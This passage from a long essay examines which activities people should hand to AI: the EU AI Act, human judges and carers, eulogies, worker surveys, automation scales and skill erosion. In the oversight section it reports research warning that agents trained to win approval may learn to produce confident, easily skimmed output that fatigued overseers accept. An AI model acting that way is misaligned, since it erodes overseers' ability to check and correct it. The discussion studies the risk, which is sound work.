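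The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's preamble states that the final decision in court must remain a human one, but a preamble has no binding force of its own.

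These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers listed uses such as the courts, and the later one covers AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. The data protection rules still apply. They would give a rejected borrower a person to complain to, but would not require that person to know anything about being poor.

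### Recognition in court and in care

Weizenbaum thought that people know some things only because they have human bodies, and others only because other people have treated them as human. One could read this as a claim about the quality of decisions. A judge who has been afraid, or has looked after a child, may understand what prison does to a family better than a program trained on case files. If that is the reason for wanting a human judge, a better machine could remove it, since the machine might predict a sentence's effects on a family more accurately than a judge who has never been short of money. Human judges and doctors often lack the relevant experience too, and patients don't reject male obstetricians for never having given birth.

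Recognition can also matter for the standing of the people involved, whether or not it improves the decision. Tasioulas argues that even if a robot judge's sentences were less biased, using one would sacrifice reciprocity among fellow citizens, an ideal he considers central to the rule of law. A human judge lives under the same law as the defendant and could go to prison for breaking it. A machine would not be in that position, however accurate it became. This loss is harder to dismiss as symbolic because a sentence condemns the offender as well as helping to prevent crime, and condemnation normally comes from somebody bound by the same rules.

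Care raises the same issue, and the evidence about what people want there is mixed. Front Porch Republic cites a 2022 study in which 55% of the sample preferred "AI-based therapy". It also cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which over half of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 31% of those users found them at least as satisfying as talking to people. Weizenbaum would have been dismayed, but some of these people may have good reasons. Someone who is ashamed of what he has done may find it easier to tell a program, because no one is there to think less of him. A patient who needs help using the toilet may prefer a machine for a similar reason. If people can claim recognition from others, they can presumably also decline it.

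The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of Catholic teaching, takes a stricter view. It is dated 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour. The encyclical starts from the belief that people have dignity simply because they exist, whatever their abilities or choices. According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), Leo asks for clearly defined responsibility at every stage, from those who design a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions. He wants human beings to remain responsible for lethal military action. He also warns that handing decisions to machines can weaken personal judgement, and that people who talk to chatbots may lose the desire to seek out other people.

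The premise about dignity does not by itself rule out a machine judge, since a fair program might treat a defendant in a way that better fits his equal worth than a prejudiced magistrate would. The argument for a human judge or carer also needs the claim that only a person can give respect, which is close to Weizenbaum's view that respect, understanding and love "are not technical problems". That claim is plausible if respect means taking someone seriously, but less so if it means treating him correctly. Leo's warning about losing the desire for company is a prediction, and the survey of teenagers can't confirm it, because lonely teenagers may be more likely to turn to AI companions in the first place.

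### Sincerity and the eulogy

A son who has to speak at his mother's funeral might give a chatbot her name, dates and profession, and read out what it writes. Most of the mourners would feel cheated if they found out, even if the speech made them cry and was better than anything he could have written, because they took the words to be what he wanted to say about her. A better chatbot would write a more moving speech, but the words still wouldn't come from him.

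The son doesn't have to compose every sentence himself. People sign printed condolence cards and say prayers written centuries ago, and they can mean every word. At many funerals, a celebrant who never met the dead person gives the address after talking to the family. A sincere speaker has to mean the words, and a eulogy also requires someone to have remembered the person and chosen what to say about her. If the son spends an evening telling the chatbot stories about his mother, throws out whatever sounds false and keeps what he recognises, the mourners have lost little. He could tell them without embarrassment how he wrote it, which is a reasonable check on whether he has handed over too much.

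A man who has let down a friend may use a chatbot to find the right words for an apology, but working out what he did wrong is part of apologising, and he skips that part if he asks the chatbot to do it. Effort also matters, partly as evidence. It doesn't make an apology sincere, but a careful letter used to show that the writer had thought about the harm he did. Now that anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, it shows much less. People who write their own lose a way of proving that they meant it, and may have to apologise in person instead.

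### Which jobs Americans would keep human

In the 2025 working paper *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested how much objections to automation depend on how well the machines perform. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first with AI as it existed then and again with an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. Participants also answered questions that measured moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for a job is wrong whatever its benefits.

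Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations with current AI to 58% with superior AI. Much of the resistance was therefore about performance and would presumably fade as machines improved. According to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a repost of a Harvard Business School article, people remained ambivalent about automating nearly 42% of occupations and found automating roughly 12% strongly repugnant. The jobs they wanted to protect included clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists. Using AI to assist human workers was far less controversial, with about 94% in favour even for current systems.

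Many of the protected jobs involve care or ceremony, which fits recognition and sincerity better than answerability. Athletes and artists don't fit any of the three, since nobody has a right to have a human in those roles. *What Will Remain for People to Do* distinguishes "preference limits", where people have a taste for something a human did, from "moral limits", where they believe a task needs human moral judgement. Finding a race between robots dull is a preference, but a defendant who objects to a robot judge is making a moral claim, even if most of the public disagrees with him.

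The sample matched the adult population in age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation, so the figures are a reasonable guide to Americans' stated views. They are less useful for predicting what Americans will accept, because the survey didn't ask people about their own occupations, and Riley says attitudes may change when automation is no longer hypothetical. The survey also asked about whole occupations, which combine different tasks. A funeral director orders coffins and files paperwork as well as sitting with the bereaved, and few families would mind a machine doing the paperwork. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes an experiment planned for May 2026 on particular decisions, including those of AI judges, with and without human oversight. It would measure people's willingness to delegate in terms of performance, equal treatment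 and cost savings, which is a better way to find out whether they object on principle or would accept a machine that was good enough.

### Who pays when people refuse the machine

Human judges and carers are scarce, and they can be prejudiced or tired. Anyone who insists on them has to compare the machine with the people actually available, and somebody may suffer if the machine isn't used.

Bail shows how much harm might come from refusing to use machines in these decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), trained a program on past cases in New York City to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. In their simulation, following the program's rankings could have cut failures to appear by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by about 40% with no increase in failures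 to appear. These results are only simulated, and the study treats bail as a prediction, which Tasioulas objects to. But his objection also partly supports using the program, because a defendant's children benefit when a court doesn't jail their parent needlessly. If even half of the estimated gain is real, a court that refuses such a program on principle is keeping people in jail for the sake of that principle, which is hard to justify to them as respect for their standing as fellow citizens.

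The case for a human judge therefore has to be weighed against other concerns. It is strongest where the judge condemns someone and several sentences would be reasonable, and weakest where the court mainly needs a forecast that people make badly. Even in sentencing, reciprocity can't justify an unlimited number of wrongly lengthened prison terms. A defendant might also be allowed to choose. If he would rather be sentenced by a program, the argument that he is owed a human judge is much weaker, although the public may still want a person to pronounce the sentence.

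Often, the alternative to care from a machine is no care at all. Weizenbaum asked whether it really helps people to prefer machine therapy to therapy from other people, but a woman with eight months left on a waiting list doesn't have that choice. If a program helps her tonight, withholding it to protect her claim on a human therapist would be perverse. The danger is that a health service with a cheap program will later see no reason to hire therapists, leaving them available only to people who can pay. That is a reason to keep funding human care and to keep her place on the list while she uses the program.

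Scarcity matters much less for the eulogy, because the mourners want to hear from the son and he is already in the room. Even if he can manage only three clumsy sentences of his own, hardly anyone will wish he had brought a better speech.

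## Handing over part of an activity

The reasons for keeping an activity human rarely apply to every part of it. A funeral director can leave the paperwork to a machine and still sit with the family, and a judge can start from a program's proposal as long as she can depart from it. Most real decisions about delegation therefore concern which parts to hand over, and to what extent.

### Scales of automation

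In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At higher levels, the computer lists the options, narrows them down, suggests one, and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest, it decides and acts without consulting anyone. Other researchers adopted the scale widely, and Sheridan later said they had taken it more seriously than he expected.

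A single scale of automation can't describe a machine that does one part of a job completely and another part not at all. A smoke alarm does all the monitoring, for example, but the people in the house decide how to respond. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. They also pointed out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, because somebody has to coordinate with the machine.

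Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these scales predict much or help anyone design highly automated systems. Their doubts matter less for a survey of what people want to hand over, because such a survey only needs to describe the options clearly.

### What workers want to keep

The older scales start from how much the machine does. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, start from how much the person does. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

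- **H1:** the AI agent handles the task on its own.
- **H2:** the agent needs minimal human input to do the task as well as it can.
- **H3:** the agent and the person form an equal partnership that does better than either alone.
- **H4:** the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5:** the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations about 844 tasks they did on a computer, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5%, and a lower one for the remaining quarter. Equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the occupations. The experts thought that agents could do most of the tasks alone in 16 occupations, including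 programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

Shao and colleagues read this as a gap between the agency workers want and the agency experts consider necessary. But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A proofreader who answers "considerable" may mean that the software misses errors, without particularly wanting to stay involved. So some of the gap is probably a disagreement about what agents can do. It isn't obvious who was right, because the experts knew more about the agents and the workers knew more about the jobs. The experts' ratings are also dated. Mathematics was one of only two occupations in which they thought most tasks needed continuous human involvement, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year and a half later.

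Another question in the survey gives better evidence of what workers want. After thinking about job losses and whether they enjoyed a task, workers said how much they would want an AI system to do it for them if it could do it completely. On average, they were in favour for 46.1% of tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, although the correlation was weak (−0.28). In arts, design and media, they were in favour for only 17.1% of tasks. One participant in that field welcomed help with tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation." This reluctance would make sense if part of the value of creative work lies in doing it, though artists also have good reason to fear for their income.

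### What people would hand over in everyday life

Wheeler and colleagues asked similar questions about life in general. They wrote 45 scenarios in nine domains, and each respondent judged one scenario from each domain. On a scale from 0 (the AI does none of the task) to 4 (it does all of it), travel had the highest average, 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, 1.51. The other six domains ranged from 1.93 for creative work to 2.26 for learning.

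The communication scenarios were drafting everyday messages, translating, summarising conversations, making appointments and dealing with customer service. These tasks are less personal than the eulogy and the apology, and few people would feel cheated to learn that a machine had booked an appointment. The averages also hide disagreement. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were for handing over the entire task and 18.7% for handing over none of it.

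Wanting more automation was linked most strongly to trust in the agent, but also to wanting the AI to take the lead, having already used AI for the task and expecting to save money. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other answers. Worry about a less fulfilling life was linked to wanting slightly less automation. Point for point, this link was about as strong as the one with expecting to save money.

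Worry about losing fulfilment could still matter a great deal for a few activities, even though its average effect was small. Many of the scenarios were errands that few people find fulfilling, such as tracking a lost suitcase. The analysis gave one average effect for all nine domains and did not test whether the worry counted for more in writing a story than in finding a suitcase. It also held constant how far people wanted the AI to lead, which could hide part of the effect, because someone who fears losing an activity may want to lead it herself for that reason.

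Wheeler and colleagues conclude from these answers that delegation has four dimensions: execution, authority, collaboration (how far the person stays involved) and leadership (how far the AI directs the work). A novelist might talk through every chapter with a chatbot and still lead throughout, while a learner might do all the exercises in a course that the AI directs. The data offer some support for distinguishing collaboration from automation, because people who thought a task needed a lot of collaboration did not want noticeably less of it automated, other things being equal.

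The evidence that people often want to keep the final say is weaker. Wheeler and colleagues had no rating scale for this and relied on respondents' written descriptions of how they would like the AI to work. Respondents asked for help or for something to work alongside in about 66% of these descriptions, and asked the AI to do the task itself in 48%. They explicitly kept the right to approve, choose or override in only 8.8%. Many others may have taken that right for granted and not mentioned it, since nobody asked them about it directly.

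### Choosing a career at four settings

Job hunting was one of the scenarios, but it combined searching for jobs, filling out applications and preparing for interviews, and left out the choice of career. Suppose a 24-year-old woman is deciding between nursing, teaching and law. An AI could list her options, rank them, recommend one, or decide for her and send the applications.

She gives up little by letting the program list careers. The program affects her choice by what it leaves out, but so does a careers adviser, and she can add to the list herself. The list may also widen her choice by including careers she had never heard of.

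To rank the options, somebody has to decide how much pay, security and usefulness to others should count. If she tells the program that security matters twice as much to her as pay, the ranking is mostly arithmetic on her own priorities. If she just asks which career would be best for her, the program has to supply the priorities. Several careers are reasonable, so the choice depends mostly on what she decides to care about, not on facts about salaries and working hours. By leaving that decision to the program, she can stop being the author of the choice, even though she hasn't acted yet and can still do whatever she likes.

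The top option in a ranking is already a recommendation, so an explicit one adds little. If she asks for the program's reasons and agrees with them, the choice is as much hers as it would be after a long talk with a friend. If she accepts because the program is usually right, she still has the final say, but the judgment behind the decision is not her own.

When the agent decides and applies, she gives up authority as well. But an agent that sends applications doesn't have to be the one that decides. If she has settled on nursing after a year of thinking about it, and tells the agent to apply to every course within fifty miles, it is doing clerical work and the choice remains hers. She would then be more of an author than someone who writes her own applications for a career a chatbot picked. How much the machine does is a poor measure of how much of the choice she has lost. (She should still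 accept the offer herself, because she can withdraw an application easily but would find it much harder to leave a course after moving to another city for it.)

People seldom have a set of priorities ready to hand over, which is a difficulty for this account. They often discover what they care about by looking at real options. If a program ranks nursing third among someone's options and she is disappointed, she has learned something about herself. A ranking can help her choose if she questions it, and it would help more if she wrote down her own order first.

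A program that had read ten years of her messages might also describe her priorities more accurately than she could, and might well predict what she would choose. But if she is truly undecided, there may not yet be a fact about her priorities to describe, and the career she enters will shape what she cares about later. Even if the prediction were correct, she would lack an answer when she wondered, on a bad night in her second year of training, why she had become a nurse. Her life could still go well. Many people have gone into the family trade without choosing it and been happy. They missed something by not choosing, but a person who finds the decision agonising may reasonably think that worth giving up.

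### Approving what one cannot assess

The obvious compromise is to let machines do the work and leave people the final say. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* contrasts a clinician who exercises authority by signing off a treatment plan with one who merely checks for a fever when an agent prompts it, and is "functioning as a thermometer". The main objection is that final authority can shrink until people are approving things they can't assess. The clinician's signature amounts to authority only if the clinician can tell a good plan from a bad one and has time to read it.

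It is hard to hand over the execution of a task without also handing over some authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that users give agents vague instructions, such as to fix a piece of code, which leave the agent a good deal of discretion about how to do it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) makes the same point and warns that small mistakes can spread through a workflow and end in altered data or deleted files. A person who approves the result has usually not approved the many small decisions behind it, and may not know about them.

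Asking for approval more often doesn't solve this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users see so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to them. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. They sum up their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also fear a feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and agents trained to win approval learn to produce more of it.

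This position paper presents no new data, and some of the evidence it cites is self-reported. Experiments on whether people accept wrong answers from AI are a better test. But part of the argument needs little experimental support, since nobody can check actions that arrive faster than they can read them. In a study by Mittal and colleagues, 73 experienced users considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. The users were judging descriptions of failures, and the study did not test whether people would catch them. If the users are right, requiring human approval works least well against the most severe failures.

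Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Users could record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or review related actions together in a batch. Employers could give overseers breaks, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and test them by planting known errors. Most of these remedies would help a competent person who is tired or bored. They would do much less for someone who never had the competence, such as a client who has never understood tax law and needs an accountant. They also would not have helped anyone approve OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof on the day it appeared.

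Another approach is to ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at set points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. This is a sensible way to use scarce attention, but Bainbridge's irony applies, because the people overseeing the most reliable agents would get the least practice.

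Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, go further into what people should delegate at all. They would make delegation depend on whether somebody can verify the result. If a task is too subjective or too complicated to check, the system should keep dividing it until each piece can be checked. They also want three safeguards for the people in charge:

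- **Friction that varies with the stakes.** Routine work would go through without interruption, but in uncertain or unexpected situations the overseer would have to give reasons or step in.
- **Limits on passing responsibility along.** When one agent hands work to another and that agent to a third, an agent at a set point would have to accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for fresh authority.
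- **Practice.** The system would sometimes give people tasks that a machine could have done, so that they don't end up able to delegate but unable to judge the outcome.

Tomašev and colleagues are also right to warn against making someone the overseer just to take the blame. A judge who signs a hundred computer-generated criminal sentences a day would be answerable for decisions they didn't control.

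Nobody has yet tested the proposal as a whole, and its rule about verification has limits. The rule works sensibly for the woman choosing a career. An agent can divide up the task and check entry requirements, deadlines and fees, but she has to decide what she cares about, because nobody can verify that answer. The rule would not protect an activity whose value lies in doing it. A machine's dovetail joint is easy to check, but a joiner may still want to cut it himself. Liability also has limits. An agent has no money, so a company would have to pay for its mistakes, and compensation would not give the woman back three years in the wrong profession.

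### What preferences can settle

For activities like the tax return, people's stated preferences are nearly all the evidence needed. The person who hands over the task gets most of the benefit and bears most of the loss, and she knows best whether she enjoys filling in forms. Designers also have good reason to let people set execution and authority separately, since people in the surveys disagree even about the same kind of task.

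People's preferences about what to hand over count for much less when someone else bears the loss. A court that wants to save time still has to answer a defendant's claim to a human judge. Preferences are also a doubtful guide to how much people should check a machine's work. Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. People who want to keep the final say may therefore choose a product that makes it meaningless, because the alternative keeps interrupting them.

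How people use AI is no more reliable a guide to what they want automated than what they say. Shao and colleagues compared their results with records of how people used the chatbot Claude in late 2024 and early 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of that use. Those occupations may be small, or their employers may not have allowed chatbots, but either way use depends on more than what people want.

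Preferences also adapt to what is available. People can stop wanting what they can't have, but with AI the danger is more often that they come to like whatever is easy to get. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, by about 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Using AI may change what people want, or people who already wanted automation may have been the first to try it, and a survey taken at one time isn't enough to determine which. Wheeler and colleagues expect that preferences may change once people have experienced an agent's benefits and errors.

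A change of preference can come from learning rather than distortion. Someone who swore she would never give up washing dishes by hand, and then bought a dishwasher, has probably learned something from the experience. Her opinion deserves weight because she has tried both ways and could easily go back. Someone who has never written a difficult letter without a chatbot is less able to judge what she would gain by doing so, and if she can no longer write one herself, her preference for the chatbot is weak evidence of which is better.

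## How convenience can weaken agency

Convenience removes the effort, waiting and attention involved in getting a result, and it is usually welcome. People who lose the ability to write a difficult letter rarely decide to give it up, and lose it by taking the easier way each time they have one to write. Anyone who thinks convenience can weaken agency has to explain how a series of sensible choices could leave a person less able to choose and act for herself.

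The worry that convenience can weaken agency now goes by the name "agency decay". In *Is Overreliance on AI Causing Agency Decay?*, Walther (2026) warns that relying too much on AI will hurt individuals and organisations in the long run. But some of the best accounts of how this could happen predate chatbots and concern heating, household appliances and industrial plants.

### The hearth and central heating

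The American philosopher Albert Borgmann thought that technology promises to make goods "available", by which he meant instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy to get. In *The Difference Between Things and Devices* (1984), he points out that warmth was not available in this sense in Montana a hundred years earlier. Somebody had to fell trees, split the logs and haul them home, and build a fire every morning. Some rooms stayed cold, and the fire could burn the house down.

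In Borgmann's description, the stove also gave each member of the family a place in the household. The mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood, and the family gathered around the hearth to work and rest. He calls such an object a "thing", because using it also means dealing with the people, skills and materials around it. Central heating is a "device". It delivers a single commodity, warmth, through hidden machinery that requires no work from the people it warms. Engineers can replace the machinery completely without users having to notice, just as a quartz watch can replace a clockwork one without confusing anyone. Borgmann called this pattern the device paradigm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, his central concern was that devices displace activities that require attention and skill, and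 so reduce people's engagement with the world.

Borgmann rejects the objection that people feel cut off from their devices only because they don't understand them, and that education would fix this. He replies that knowing how a device works is purely "cerebral" if its owner can't tend it, repair it or get better at using it. His reply applies well to chatbots. Someone who asks one for a letter of condolence gets the commodity, a finished letter, without the engagement of writing it, even if she understands how the chatbot works.

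Borgmann's picture of the past is too rosy, though. He concedes that people often found the work around a stove burdensome, and the children who tended the firebox may have wanted to do something else. His main witness to the old world of work is George Sturt, the last in a line of English wheelwrights, who remembered the tie between employer and employed as one of "kindly feeling" but was himself the employer. The hearth example also shows a loss of engagement, which isn't yet a loss of agency, because a family with central heating can use the hours it saves for something it cares about more. *The Moral Complexion of Consumption*, a later paper by Borgmann, recommends accepting this kind of consumption in some areas of life and making room for more demanding practices in others. That is reasonable advice, but it leaves people to work out which areas are which.

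### When convenience overrules a preference

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, connected convenience more directly with choice in a 2018 essay for The New York Times. He explained the connection in *The Tyranny of Convenience*, an interview with The Art of Manliness. Wu liked cooking over charcoal but noticed that he kept avoiding it because it was inconvenient, and he began to wonder whether he or convenience controlled his choices. Similarly, a driver who goes only where parking is easy has let parking determine where she goes.

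On any one busy evening, Wu could have preferred gas after taking everything into account, as an economist might argue. That explanation is harder to believe if he puts off the charcoal every time for three years and regrets it. Wu suggests that people can usually tell afterwards what an experience has done for them, and regret is at least some evidence that a choice didn't reflect what the person cared about.

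Wu doesn't reject convenience in general. He thinks it had noble origins in washing machines, vacuum cleaners and quick-cooking oats, which promised to free women from days of drudgery. More recent technologies, such as playlists and Facebook pages, reduce the mental effort of choosing, according to a passage from Wu's essay that Newport quotes in *Tim Wu on the Tyranny of Convenience*. Unlike a washing machine, a service that picks someone's music makes some of their decisions for them. Companies can also make a convenient service hard to leave. In Columbia Magazine's *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’*, Wu gives the example of Amazon, whose customers would have to type in their card numbers again to shop elsewhere.

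Wu's observations show how convenience could weaken agency without coercion or trickery. He still wanted to cook over charcoal, and nobody stopped him. But these are one man's observations, so they don't show how often people give up what they prefer for convenience.

### Operators who no longer operate

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains how skill is lost in more detail than Borgmann or Wu does. It is about the people who run automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. An experienced operator can move the output of a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become a novice again. This operator has to take over when something has gone wrong,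 which is when the job calls for more skill than usual.

Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge illustrates this by asking readers to think of a subject they once passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Those later operators would lack the skills because they had never learned them.

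Bainbridge thought that supervising the machine was no easier. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't easily judge which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She knew of one plant where the managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with how much skill matters to the people who have it, since operators who have kept their skill know that they can take over if they have to.

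Her argument is most convincing when a person must step in quickly and nobody else can do it for them. Much of what people hand to machines in daily life doesn't fit that description. If tax software breaks down in March, taxpayers can hire an accountant, so it hardly matters that they have forgotten how to do their own returns.

### The erosion argument

These observations can be combined into an argument that convenience gradually wears agency away:

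1. Each handover is reasonable by itself, because the machine gives a good enough result for less effort.
2. Skill that a person doesn't use decays.
3. As her skill decays, doing the task herself becomes less attractive, so the next handover is more reasonable than the last.
4. As she loses the ability to do the task, she also loses the ability to judge how well the machine does it.
5. In the end she loses the ability to form aims of her own.

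The first three steps form a loop, which *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) describes mathematically. In this model, people's skill grows when they practise and learn from their errors, and decays when they delegate. Their reliance on the machine rises and falls with its short-term performance. As a result, two people who start with slightly different skills or habits can end up far apart, and good early results can hide later losses. The model shows that this loop is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how quickly people lose skills.

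Step 4 is true of only some tasks. Diners can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook, but a client who can't draft a contract may not notice a missing clause until she needs it. Research has hidden faults of this kind too. Alberto, in *How AI Is Taking Away Your Ability to Do Your Own Work*, a post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes using AI to collect 500 pages of good material and then having no idea what to do with it, since he would normally have made the connections while searching. He argues that people who only evaluate a machine's work get worse at evaluating, as their understanding of the task becomes less accurate. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study that followed AI users over three waves, reports signs of such a decline.

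Step 5 is the weakest. It moves from particular skills to something much more general, and needs support of its own.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The following figures are invented to illustrate the first three steps. Suppose an analyst writes a regular report, and her skill, which is also the quality of her report, is 60 out of 100. Each year of practice adds 5 points, up to a ceiling of 90. Each year without practice removes 15% of her remaining skill. Writing the report herself takes effort equivalent to 10 points, so today she gets a net 50. A machine's report scores 55 and takes her no effort.

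| Years from now | Skill if she practises | Net result of her own work | Skill if she delegates | Net result if she took the work back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 65 | 55 | 51 | 41 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 43 | 33 |
| 3 | 75 | 65 | 37 | 27 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 31 | 21 |
| 5 | 85 | 75 | 27 | 17 |

Delegating gives her a net 55 today, against 50 for doing the work herself. If she practises anyway, she matches the machine after a year and gets a net 75 after five, 20 points more than the machine gives her. If she delegates for five years, which looks like the better choice at each point, her skill falls to about 27. Taking the work back would then give her 17, so the advantage of delegating has grown from 5 points to 38.

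Going back would be slow. Improving by 5 points a year, she would need eight years of practice before her own report beat the machine's again, and she would not make up for the worse reports in between until the eighteenth year. By the time she considers going back, it may therefore be rational to stay with the machine. If she had practised instead, her report would have been only 5 points worse in the first year. An analyst who thought three years ahead would avoid the trap, but one who looks no further than this year's report, or whose employer looks no further, would fall into it.

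But if the machine scores 95, thinking ahead makes no difference. Her skill can't rise above 90, which is worth 80 after effort, so practice is never worthwhile for the sake of the report. The same is true of any machine that scores more than 80, and even of one that starts at 55 and improves by 5 points a year, because it stays 5 points ahead of her until she reaches her ceiling, and then its lead grows. The argument for practising to get better results therefore assumes that people can outperform the machine, which is risky to assume after the events of 2026 in mathematics.

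She might still want the skill for when the machine breaks down. If the machine produced nothing, five years of practice would be worth about 58 points to her, the difference between 75 and 17. With one breakdown in every ten reports, the benefit averages about 6 points a report, and with one in a thousand it is almost nothing. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) builds Bainbridge's irony into a model of firms and workers, in which more reliable AI also makes the skill less necessary. Maintaining rarely used skills makes sense where a single failure could be catastrophic, as on an aircraft, but an ordinary report doesn't justify it.

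Once the machine is much better than the analyst at writing reports, the argument from skill mostly fails, and she needs another reason to write her own. She may love the work, or somebody may be entitled to her judgement. If neither is true, she should probably let the machine write them.

### Writing, calculators and Otto's notebook

People have given up skills before and been better off for it. Writing is the oldest example. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invents letters and presents them to King Thamus as an "elixir of memory and wisdom". Thamus replies that letters will make people forgetful, because they will stop practising their memory, and will give them the appearance of wisdom without the reality. His objection is step 2 of the erosion argument, and he was probably right. Few readers now could recite a long poem. But writing made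 so much else possible that hardly anyone would give it up to get those skills back.

The example shows that people can lose a skill without losing agency. It is less useful for predicting the effects of AI, because a scroll only stores words, and its reader still has to work out what they mean and whether they are true. Socrates also complains that written words give the same answer however often anyone questions them. A chatbot is better in this respect, since a student can ask it to explain a hard passage another way and may understand more as a result. But she can also have it interpret the passage for her, which a scroll cannot do.

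Calculators are a closer precedent, and with them the erosion of agency stops early. Someone who uses a calculator still decides what to calculate, and if she has a rough sense of the answer, she will notice when she has pressed a wrong key. Calculators also do one narrow job almost perfectly and don't take over the next one. A chatbot can choose the calculation, carry it out, and write the recommendation that follows from it. The calculator precedent is reassuring where people use AI for a narrow job whose result they can roughly check.

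A deeper objection is that someone who relies on a machine may not have lost anything. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if everyone would call what it does thinking had it happened inside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and finds that it is on 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, simply recalls it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. On this view, an analyst with a reliable machine has moved part of her ability outside her head, and taking the machine away would be more like injuring her than making her independent again.

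Otto's case is convincing because of four features. He rarely acts without the notebook, he can consult it easily, he trusts what he finds in it, and the information is there because he once consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that the fourth feature is necessary for belief. For agency it matters a great deal. A chatbot on a phone can have the first three features for someone who uses it all day, but much of what it tells her is new to her. Otto's automatic trust is sensible because he is trusting his own earlier judgement. Automatic trust in a stream of new advice is closer to credulity. (If she has the chatbot keep her own notes and decisions, it is much more like Otto's notebook, and can strengthen her agency as the notebook strengthens his.)

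Extending the mind doesn't protect it from error. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who wrote the museum's address in his notebook as 51st Street by mistake, and so walks to the wrong place. They also suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If someone's mind extends into a chatbot, a company owns part of that mind and can change it overnight. Accepting the extended mind therefore replaces the worry about lost skill with a worry about who controls the machine, which is hardly less serious.

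### Larger aims, or none

Step 5 is the prediction that people who delegate enough will stop forming aims of their own. Defenders of delegation expect it instead to free people for larger aims. Household appliances are good evidence for their view. A woman who no longer spent all day washing clothes could study law, and washing by hand had taught her no skills she would need for legal work.

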